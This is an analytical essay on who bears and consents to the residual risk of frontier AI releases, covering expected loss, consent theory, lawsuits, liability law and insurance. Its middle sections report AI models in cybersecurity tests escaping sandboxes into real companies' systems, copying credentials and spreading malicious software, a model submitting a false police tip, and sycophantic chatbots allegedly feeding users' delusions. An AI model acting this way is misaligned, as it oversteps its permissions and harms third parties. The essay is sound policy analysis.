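# Who bears the residual risk of frontier AI deployment, and who consented to it

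## What does it mean to bear a risk, and to consent to it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The few companies that train these models and release them to the public, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are usually called frontier developers. Before a release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards against misuse. The residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied these safeguards and decided to go ahead. Some of it falls on the company and its customers, but it can also fall on people who have never used the model, people in other countries and people not yet born. This raises a legal and economic question about who suffers the loss if something goes wrong and who pays for it, and an ethical and political question about whether the people exposed to the risk agreed to it and how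 much it matters if they did not.

### One release

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, went only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the release, describes how the company reached that decision.

Testing came first, and much of it concerned biological and chemical weapons. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Specialists who worked through attack scenarios, generally with a version stripped of its safeguards, were less impressed. The biologists gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and reviewers caught errors of scale,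 as well as figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make such a weapon, and chose to proceed as if it would.

So Anthropic added safeguards. Automatic filters screen requests in real time, and only approved users can be exempted. The company pays outsiders who find ways round the filters, is ready to respond rapidly to new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), and guards the model's files against theft. With these safeguards, it judged the remaining catastrophic risk from known types of weapons to be "low, but still not negligible", and released the model. For misalignment, the danger that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" because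 incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

Ten weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the same arrangement for the successor, in which strong safeguards on one version allow the company to offer it to everyone. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that release, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low, but called Anthropic's threshold judgements "a function of vibes". That is a little unfair to the testing, which is extensive, but the criticism has some merit because the final estimate is a word, even though the tests produce many numbers.

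Anthropic is not unusual in this. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a comparison of developers' safety policies with international risk management standards, found that the policies often leave the definition of risk implicit. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured ways to estimate residual risk from safeguard tests. How a developer measures residual risk is a separate question from how it decides that "low" is low enough.

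### Expected loss

Risk analysts do have a standard definition, and it is worth having even where nobody can fill in the numbers. As Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains, they multiply the probability of an unwanted event by a measure of how bad it would be. The result is the expected loss:

expected loss = probability × size of the loss

When several accidents are possible, the analyst multiplies the probability of each by the harm it would cause and adds up the results. By this measure, a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person is five times as bad as a 1 in 50 chance.

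The rule works well for things that happen often. In Hansson's example, the expected number of road deaths in a region is 300 a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without. About 100 more people really will die each year without compulsory belts, because chance evens out over so many separate accidents. The rule works much less well for a rare disaster, as two invented cases show.

Suppose a mine has a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people, and a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of a leak that kills 1,000,000 people. Both have an expected loss of one death a year. Over a century, the mine will have about ten accidents and about 100 deaths, and a total below 40 or above 160 would be surprising. The laboratory will almost certainly kill no one, because a leak happens in only about 1 century in 10,000, but that leak would kill a million people. The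 laboratory's average is also 100 deaths per century, but no actual century will have a death toll close to that.

The difference matters a great deal to whoever has to pay. Suppose each death requires $10 million in compensation. Both the mine and the laboratory should then set aside $10 million a year. This works for the mine, which has an accident about every ten years, at a typical cost of $100 million. After a hundred years, the laboratory would have saved $1 billion (ignoring interest), which is one ten-thousandth of the $10 trillion it would owe for its accident.

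The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* describes a common intuition that very large disasters deserve extra weight, which would make the laboratory's risk *morally* worse too. A defender of expected loss can answer that society makes thousands of decisions about risk, and if it minimises expected loss in all of them, chance evens out across the whole set. Hansson accepts this up to a point, since a larger set of decisions can absorb a larger catastrophe. But some events, such as a nuclear war, are too large for any set of decisions to even out, and the argument from long-run averages does not apply to them. This does not prove that the intuition is correct, but it means that equal expected loss is not enough to show that two risks are morally equal when one involves the kind of harm that most worries people about AI.

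### Who decides, who benefits, who is harmed, who pays

A single figure for expected loss also leaves out who bears the loss. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion, or let the gas out, which exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 chance of death. The expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is let out, so minimising expected deaths means sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse, because of what it does to that one man. A reader can disagree with him about the case, since ten deaths is a lot, and still accept that the two options distribute the risk differently, which the totals don't show.

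Hermansson and Hansson (2007), in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, distinguish between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, adds that one person can hold several of these roles, and that certain combinations are ethically problematic. Questions of compensation require a fourth role, the person who pays after the harm has happened.

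A mountaineer who climbs alone, with savings to cover a rescue, holds all four. In most cases, they are split among different people. In another of Hansson's examples, a polluting plant in Sweden brings the country economic advantages that outweigh the total damage to health. The owners decide to run it, presumably with a permit from the authorities. The whole population gets some of the benefit, but the neighbours breathe the pollution and get a much smaller share of the advantages than of the harm. Who pays depends on whether the law lets the neighbours sue. If it does, the plant pays; otherwise, the neighbours or taxpayers cover the medical bills.

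The developer decides whether to release an AI model. Its customers benefit, its investors hope to, and many others may too if the model speeds up medical research. Those who would suffer in a catastrophe need not belong to any of these groups, since an epidemic that someone started with a model's help would spread beyond the model's subscribers. A third party is someone harmed by a system that they neither supplied nor chose to use. Third parties depend on decisions that they do not make, and *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) counts this dependence as a risk in its own right, because the person who decides may fail in a responsibility towards them, and that failure can wrong or harm them.

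### Prevention, transfer and compensation

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. Externalities are a problem partly because they are unfair and partly because they create bad incentives. Suppose the owner of the Swedish plant could fit a filter for $1 million a year that would spare the neighbours $3 million a year in illness. The filter is worth buying for everyone taken together, but the owner has no financial reason to buy it, because he would pay the $1 million and get none of the $3 million. A developer considering another month of safety testing is in a similar position, since the delay would reduce its sales while much of the added safety would go to strangers. The similarity is only partial because a serious accident would hurt the developer too.

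Fitting the filter would be prevention, which makes the harm less likely or smaller, so fewer people would fall ill. If the owner bought liability insurance instead, the financial risk would pass to an insurer, who collects a premium and pays the claims, but just as many people would fall ill. Compensation is the money that the owner, the insurer or the state pays the sick neighbours afterwards. It can replace lost wages, but it can't undo an illness, and someone who has died will never receive it.

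These measures affect one another. If the neighbours have a right to compensation from the owner, the owner has to pay the $3 million and so has a reason to buy the $1 million filter. Insurance can remove that reason. An owner whose premium is the same with or without a filter saves $1 million by leaving it out, and the insurer pays for the consequences. Taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss is called moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting the plant, charging careful customers less, or making customers pay the first part of every loss. Each of these methods requires the insurer to recognise care, which is easier with filters than with AI models.

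Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that work on responsible AI has concentrated on prevention and neglected what happens after harm occurs, particularly for third parties and across borders. For insurance to work, the paper explains, someone has to sort risks into classes, pool them and estimate at least roughly how likely and how large the losses are. This works well for individual health care, but insurance markets have not been able to absorb the losses from collective, slow and system-wide damage such as climate change. A residual risk that an AI system's own developer can describe only as "low" is much harder to price than the risk from the mine in the example above, which is of a kind insurers understand.

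### Agreeing to a risk

Consent, like money, can make it acceptable to expose someone to danger. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), begins with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to open for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

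Any sensible passenger would say no, and the passengers in this story are unusually well placed to do so. All three are present and know the odds, and refusing would delay them by only five minutes. The driver shares the danger and asks them first. The crew of the ship passing below, on whom the taxi might land, would gain nothing from the jump, and the passengers can't consent for them. Häggström uses the taxi to argue that AI companies act wrongly when they release ever stronger models, since nobody has reliable odds, far more is at stake, and the companies have asked almost none of the people exposed. Whether that conclusion follows depends a good deal on what would count as asking.

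The driver seeks actual consent, which is agreement that a person has in fact given, knowing what is at stake and free to refuse. The familiar case is the patient who hears about the dangers of an operation and then signs the form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, asking for such consent came to dominate clinical practice only in the twentieth century, when it replaced the older assumption that the doctor knows best.

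Actual consent is hard to extend beyond individual medical care. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) holds that the consent of those affected is the most promising justification for centralised decisions that impose risks, but that actual consent is impossible to obtain when a decision affects large numbers of people. Hansson points out that if everyone had to agree, you could veto my driving in your town, I could veto your coal fire, and we would all block each other. Philosophers have therefore looked for substitutes for actual consent.

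Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from what a person does, such as using a product or accepting its benefits. Someone who orders dinner in a restaurant agrees to pay for it without saying so. Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give if they were informed and reasonable, whether or not they have given it. A surgeon relies on it when an unconscious patient needs emergency surgery.

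Collective consent is agreement that a group gives through a procedure, such as a vote or a law. When the flat owners in a building vote to replace the roof, those who voted against it must also pay their share, because they accepted the building's rules when they bought their flats. But if snow slides off the new roof into the garden next door, the owners cannot use their majority to justify this to the neighbour, who had no vote.

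## How does the harm reach people who never used the system?

People who have never used a chatbot can still be harmed because of one. A user may hurt someone else after long conversations with a model, or a criminal may use a model to break into a company's network or, in the worst forecasts, to make a pathogen. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers and websites by itself, may do damage on someone else's system. Because so many businesses build on the same few models, a single fault could cause failures in thousands of places at once. People have already been harmed in some of these ways, while others are still mostly forecasts.

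### Users who hurt someone else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who had spent months telling ChatGPT about a conspiracy against him, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in San Francisco that December, in one of the first lawsuits over a homicide blamed on a chatbot. The estate alleges that ChatGPT's replies confirmed his delusions, including that his mother was watching him through a printer and had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. Its claims about what OpenAI knew concern the model in general. It alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, into one week over its safety team's objections. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filing. Most of this account comes from the estate.

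The alleged mechanism is that developers train models partly on what users like, and users like agreement. A chatbot can therefore confirm the beliefs of a user who is losing touch with reality, when relatives and doctors would refuse to. Anyone this user then endangers takes no part in the conversation and can't see it.

The lawsuits over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, concern OpenAI's decision not to warn the police about the attacker. After the shooting, OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content and had considered telling the police, but decided that the account did not show an imminent enough danger. In early September 2026, witnesses to the shooting brought 30 new lawsuits against the company. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames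 OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). On 21 September, the province itself sued in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Both sets of claims were at an early stage that autumn.

The province's case looks stronger than the Adams estate's on knowledge, because OpenAI had seen this particular account and banned it. It may be weaker on causation. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack depends on what they would have done with the information. OpenAI also had to decide whether to call without knowing which of the many violent conversations on its service would end in violence. But the people at the school had no say in where the company set its threshold for calling the police, and they bore the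 risk if it was too high.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports another such claim, a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. The total number of lawsuits doesn't measure how many third parties were injured, though. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by American states and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October. Many of the states' accusations repeat those that Meta had just settled over teenagers on social media, so they concern harm to users rather than to third parties.

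The lawsuits establish that chatbots could plausibly contribute to a user's violence against others, and that the victims can be people who never used the product. They cannot show how much violence chatbots add overall. People with delusions killed relatives long before chatbots existed, and chatbots may also have dissuaded some users from violence, which no court case would record.

### Criminals with a capable assistant

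In August 2025, Anthropic described one of the clearest criminal cases. An extortionist had used its coding agent to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and steal their data. The agent helped choose what to steal and how much to demand, and some of the demands exceeded $500,000. The extortionist could attack a hospital whether or not it was Anthropic's customer, and patients were exposed because the hospitals held their records.

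Extortion is an old crime, so the harm that matters here is the part that would not have happened without AI. In its September 2026 threat report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) calls this "uplift" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. The company thinks criminals gain more from working faster at every stage of an attack, against more targets and with fewer resources, than from AI inventing new ways to break into software, a common worry that it considers too narrow. If that is right, small organisations have the most reason to worry. A small clinic used to be protected partly because it was not worth a skilled attacker's time, and that protection weakens as each attack takes less time.

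Biology is different because the evidence is about what could happen. In *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, compares contamination that closes a laboratory with an infectious release that spreads beyond it. Both can be expensive, but the release can go on causing harm after the laboratory has stopped work. How far it spreads depends partly on how quickly someone detects and contains it. It can cross borders, and some of the losses may appear late, with no clear link to their cause. Biology could therefore injure far more third parties than any other route. It also involves several organisations, since one may supply the model, another make the biological material and a third run the experiment.

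The safeguards against this have already had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing on platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. The company considers it very unlikely that this raised the risk in the real world, partly because most of the conversations were short. That seems reasonable, and nobody has linked the gap to any injury. The more worrying part is that Anthropic itself infers it is now more likely to have similar problems it doesn't know about. Months later, the company also raised its published assessment of the risk that its models posed in February 2026.

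### Agents on other people's systems

An AI agent can cause harm that nobody intended. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in three incidents, Claude models had gained access without permission to the systems of three outside organisations.

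In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet connection, but it did have one because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests. When a model couldn't reach its fictional target, or found what looked like an opening elsewhere, it went on to real systems and generally treated them as part of the exercise. In one incident, a model copied passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful software on a public site for programmers, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was up. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it collected there to get further into the company's systems.

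The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and continued. Another considered the possibility early but reasoned that the targets weren't real. The newest stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The company sees this as reason for cautious optimism but concedes that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

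Six of the 141,006 test runs were involved, or about 1 in 23,500. The rate is low, but developers run such tests in enormous numbers, and the search had missed some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which staff had found while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it was naming two faults in the models themselves: a tendency to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

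The victims were poorly placed to discover these incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusion. In another incident, Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model came to a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. This happened on 18 July, but according to CBS News, Philadelphia police did not learn of it until 7 October. The direct harm was probably small, but a false lead takes up detectives' time and could give a grieving family false hope. Two days after the police were notified, the White House's new AI task force demanded that companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models"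 (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

In November four advocacy groups sued five AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refers to thousands of suspected incidents under investigation and lists unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and to vote data in the state of Georgia. These are allegations, drawn largely from press reports. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that the model got past the paywall on its own. *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (Compton, 2026) gives state officials' milder account, that the data were publicly available and the model never reached the voter registration system.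 Both accounts can be true, because a state can charge for public records, but taking a public record without paying is far less serious than tampering with an election.

Most of these agents were not released products. The four Claude models in the hacking incidents ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, and the company believes those safeguards would have prevented the incidents. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the residual risk of a released model. They do show that tests meant to inform a release decision expose outsiders to some risk before that decision is made.

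### One fault in many places

The routes so far involve one user, one criminal or one agent at a time. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) worry more about simultaneous failures. They report that three companies provide the models behind over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of insured businesses at once. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and many of the others work in insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though insurers would lose money by exaggerating what they can cover.

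Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system to check prescriptions, and each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the systems fail independently, about one hospital has a failure each year, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 1,000 rely on the same model and fail only when the model does, they all fail together once in a thousand years on average. As with the mine and the laboratory, the expected loss is the same, but no neighbouring hospital can help. The patients, who didn't choose the software and may not know it exists, lose the most.

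In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The company began to withdraw it three days later, and afterwards admitted that it could validate users' doubts and fuel their anger. One training decision had changed the behaviour of a product with hundreds of millions of users. No one has shown that the update harmed a third party, but a change like it could quickly raise the risk to people like Suzanne Adams in many homes at once.

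The 80% figure measures how concentrated the market is, which indicates how far a fault could spread but not how likely one is. Businesses on the same provider may also use different versions of its models, with their own checks, in which case a fault in one version would not affect all of them. The larger consequences are also forecasts. Trout and colleagues describe a disaster that does around $100 billion of direct damage and then costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years, as insurers withdraw cover and businesses stop adopting AI. They point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the market for terrorism insurance collapsed, delaying large construction projects. In such a slowdown, people who had never had anything to do with AI would lose their jobs.

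Whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use is a separate question. Trout and colleagues compare an index of incidents with an index of usage, because a growing number of incidents may only mean that more people are using AI. Each index combines several data sources, and they recalculate the ratio with one or two sources left out to check that the result doesn't depend on any single source. They also discuss biases on both sides. The hacking incidents above illustrate an obvious one, since an incident never enters the data if the victim doesn't notice it and the developer doesn't look for it.

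Even a perfect ratio would measure the risk to users better than the risk to bystanders. Imagine that AI systems cause 100 accidents in a million tasks one year and 200 accidents in four million tasks the next. Each task is now half as likely to cause an accident, which is good news for prospective users, but bystanders as a group have suffered twice as many accidents. The ratio also counts a false police tip and a death equally unless someone weights incidents by severity. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting worse, and contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful death suits of 2025 and 2026.

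### Third parties who gain

People who never use AI can also benefit from it. A patient may take a drug that researchers found sooner with a model's help. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Only some organisations and countries have had access to Mythos Preview, but when a software maker uses such a model to repair a flaw, everyone who runs the software is safer. Deployment exposes people to risks they never asked for, but stopping it would also take these benefits away from them.

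The best-known figures on the gains are also forecasts. Trout and colleagues cite International Monetary Fund estimates that AI will raise output over ten years by up to 5.4% in the United States and up to 4.4% in the European Union. Under their growth assumptions, the American gain comes to nearly $2 trillion a year by the end of the decade. Shared equally among 350 million people, that would be about $5,600 each, but a forecast of total output doesn't show whether the money will go to a retired nurse or a shareholder in a data centre.

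In the Fund's model, a country's productivity gain from AI is proportional to its score on an index of how prepared it is for AI. The damage from a pandemic would not follow that index, and might well be greater where hospitals are weakest. If both forecasts are roughly right, some of the people with the least to gain from AI would be among the most exposed to its worst failures. This is an inference from two separate forecasts, neither of which tracks both gains and losses for the same people.

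The observed harms have fallen on particular people and organisations, such as a company whose data a model copied during a test. Any benefits these victims get from AI reach them as members of the public, not as compensation for the harm.

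## Who pays today when a frontier model causes a large loss?

Suppose a freight company schedules its deliveries with an AI agent built on a frontier model. One night, while looking for a faster way to book loading times, the agent gets into the control system of another company's cold-storage warehouse and changes a setting that turns off the cooling. By morning, $50 million of medicine has spoiled. The warehouse company has never bought an AI product, but it bears the loss first, because nobody has to compensate it until there is a settlement or a court order.

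The warehouse can then try to pass the loss on. It may claim on its property insurance, if the policy covers this kind of accident. It can also sue the freight company, which may try to recover the money from the developer. The developer may have liability insurance. Any loss that none of them covers stays with the warehouse or falls on the state. This can work for a $50 million loss, though slowly. It fails if nobody else is legally responsible, or if the responsible company doesn't have the money.

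### Contracts the victim never signed

Developers' standard terms limit what their users can claim. OpenAI's terms of use that took effect in December 2024 capped its liability to a user at the greater of $100 and the fees the user had paid over the previous twelve months. Where courts uphold the cap, someone on a $20-a-month plan who loses a business because of a bad answer could recover at most $240.

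Business customers often get an indemnity as well, which is the developer's promise to defend them and pay the damages if someone else sues them over a particular kind of harm. The best-known indemnities cover copyright. If a novelist sues an advertising agency over text that a model produced, the developer pays the agency's lawyers and whatever the novelist wins, provided the agency kept to the conditions. In *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), the law firm Ropes & Gray expected that businesses might now ask for stronger promises about training data. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has disclosed indemnities with no cap.

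The warehouse never accepted OpenAI's terms or anyone else's, so a cap on users' claims doesn't limit what it can demand. It also can't enforce the indemnity unless the contract gives it that right, which would be unusual. It has to rely on tort law, the general law of wrongful harm, and will usually have to persuade a court that the freight company or the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to meet that duty, and so caused the loss. The indemnity might still help indirectly, since a small freight company that couldn't find $50 million could pay if the developer had promised to cover the loss. But an indemnity limited to copyright claims wouldn't cover a loss caused by a cooling system.

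Third parties do sometimes get paid. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (Nolan, 2025) puts this at around $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works. Those authors had advantages that most bystanders would lack. Each could point to a title on a list, American copyright law sets damages per work without proof of financial loss, and the defendant could afford to pay. Someone who catches an engineered disease could show a hospital bill, but probably wouldn't know whether the attacker had used a model, or which one.

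### Does the developer owe anything?

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better than new rules, and that Trump wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of control. But it is unclear what existing law requires, because courts have set few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between the company that trained a model and the business that gave it a task. In the warehouse case, the freight company can say it never told the agent to touch anyone's cooling system, and the developer can say it doesn't control what customers connect their agents to. Both statements could be true, and the warehouse could lose its claims against both companies.

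Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. This helps the warehouse, which would still have to show that someone was careless or that the product was defective.

Bystanders harmed by Anthropic's models have to rely on tort law, as with any other company, even though Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, explains that this status requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of those "materially affected by our conduct". Delaware law, which governs the company, gives outsiders no right to sue to enforce this duty.

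Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit developers' liability and to expand it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would have protected developers from civil claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers published certain technical information and weren't reckless. A patient hurt by a doctor's reliance on a model would then have had to seek compensation from the doctor. The bill did not reach a vote that year. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would have let people sue over AI systems as defective products.

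The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from late 2026, comes closer to addressing the warehouse's problem. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As described, it would fit the freight agent well, along with the test models that broke into outside companies' systems. It less clearly fits a criminal who gets a model to do exactly what he wants. Neither the draft nor any of its main rivals in Congress is law.

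In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault in developing or using an AI system had caused a loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if no one was careless. When a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the loss, a court can presume what the victim can't prove, and the developer then has to disprove it.

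Bystanders can claim under the directive, and a manufacturer can't contract out of it. The manufacturer owes the victim just as much if an outsider, such as a hacker exploiting a weakness, contributed to the harm. But only individuals can claim, for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. The warehouse company would get nothing for its spoiled stock, whereas a night watchman injured when the cooling failed could sue. Courts have also yet to settle what counts as a defect in a model that nobody can make perfectly safe.

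### More than the developer has

Even if the law made a developer liable for all the damage its model caused, the developer couldn't pay more than its assets and insurance covered. A person or company that can't pay the full damages a court would award is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so they will take only as much care as if the damage were $30,000. Large companies can be judgment-proof too. In Shavell's other example, an electricity company with assets of only $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would never have to pay for most of it.

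Call the probability of an accident *p*, the loss *L* and the developer's assets *A*. With no insurance,

developer's expected payment = *p* × min(*L*, *A*)

where min(*L*, *A*) is the smaller of the two. Anthropic makes a convenient example because its finances are now public. It has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports. Round that down to $130 billion, and imagine a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that costs $1 trillion. Both accident figures are invented.

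The expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. The developer's expected payment is 0.1% of $130 billion, or $130 million a year. Others bear the remaining $870 million, or 87% of the total. That percentage is the same whether the chance of the loss is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, because the probability cancels out. But it depends heavily on the size of the loss. The company could in principle pay for a $100 billion disaster in full, while a $10 trillion disaster would leave almost 99% of the loss to others.

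Cash on hand is a rough measure of what victims could collect. A company can also raise money on its future profits, although investors might be reluctant to fund a developer whose product had just caused a trillion dollars of damage. Other creditors would have claims too. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the suppliers could claim all of that in a bankruptcy, and shared the $130 billion with the victims in proportion to what each was owed, the victims would get about $72 billion, or 7% of their loss. That is an extreme case, since suppliers could resell much of the computing power, but it suggests that victims would probably collect less than $130 billion.

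The 87% also gives the developer less reason to spend on safety. Let *x* be the developer's yearly spending on care and *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*, but a developer that considers only its own money minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*. It stops spending when another dollar of care would reduce its own expected losses by only a dollar, even though that dollar would still reduce society's by about $7.70.

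Suppose a new safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the probability of the accident. It would reduce the total expected loss by $500 million a year but the developer's own expected payment by only $65 million, so liability gives the developer too little reason to buy it. A different safeguard might halve the damage, from $1 trillion to $500 billion, without changing the probability. This would also reduce the total expected loss by $500 million a year, but it would save the developer nothing, because the developer would lose its $130 billion either way.

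These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that this weakens the judgment-proof problem, because a company that takes proper care is not liable. If courts required the $100 million safeguard, a developer that bought it would no longer expect to pay $130 million a year, for a net saving of $30 million.

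That is a real advantage of negligence, but victims bear all the remaining risk, $500 million a year in this example, because a developer that has bought the safeguard owes them nothing. Under strict liability, they could at least recover what the developer's assets would cover. The advantage also depends on courts knowing which safeguards to require, and they have hardly begun to work that out for frontier models.

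There is good evidence that companies behave this way in other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong effects of this kind. In one of them, the economist Judson Boomhower found that a new insurance requirement for oil and gas drilling in Texas drove out many of the riskiest small producers, and environmental damage fell. Trout also discusses a complication, which is that safety is slightly cheaper for a company that would lose the money anyway in a ruinous accident. With a 0.1% chance of ruin, though, the discount is only a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

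A frontier developer has much more to lose than a small driller. An accident that cost it $130 billion would destroy the company, and its managers and staff would presumably also care about the victims. But Trout finds other pressures against caution. Developers are racing for market share, and much of the benefit of one company's safety research goes to its competitors. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of them all, but each has reason to leave prevention to the others. Young companies with optimistic founders may also underestimate the danger. Trout expects incentives to be worst where the victims are outsiders, partly because customers harmed by a product can punish its developer by going elsewhere.

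### What insurers will cover

Insurers provide 90% of the money that victims receive in tort cases, by one estimate that Trout cites. A developer could in theory insure against the whole trillion-dollar loss, but at the odds above, an insurer would have to charge at least $1 billion a year to break even. By Shavell's argument, the developer wouldn't want this policy, because $870 million of the premium would cover losses it would otherwise never have to bear. A company that cares only about its average costs would buy no insurance at all.

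Insurers don't seem eager to sell this coverage either. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes Anthropic's admission in its October filing that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies fill such filings with remote dangers to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the insurance, since Anthropic knows what it has been able to buy. The warning was for investors and not the public, as Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks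 to investors*.

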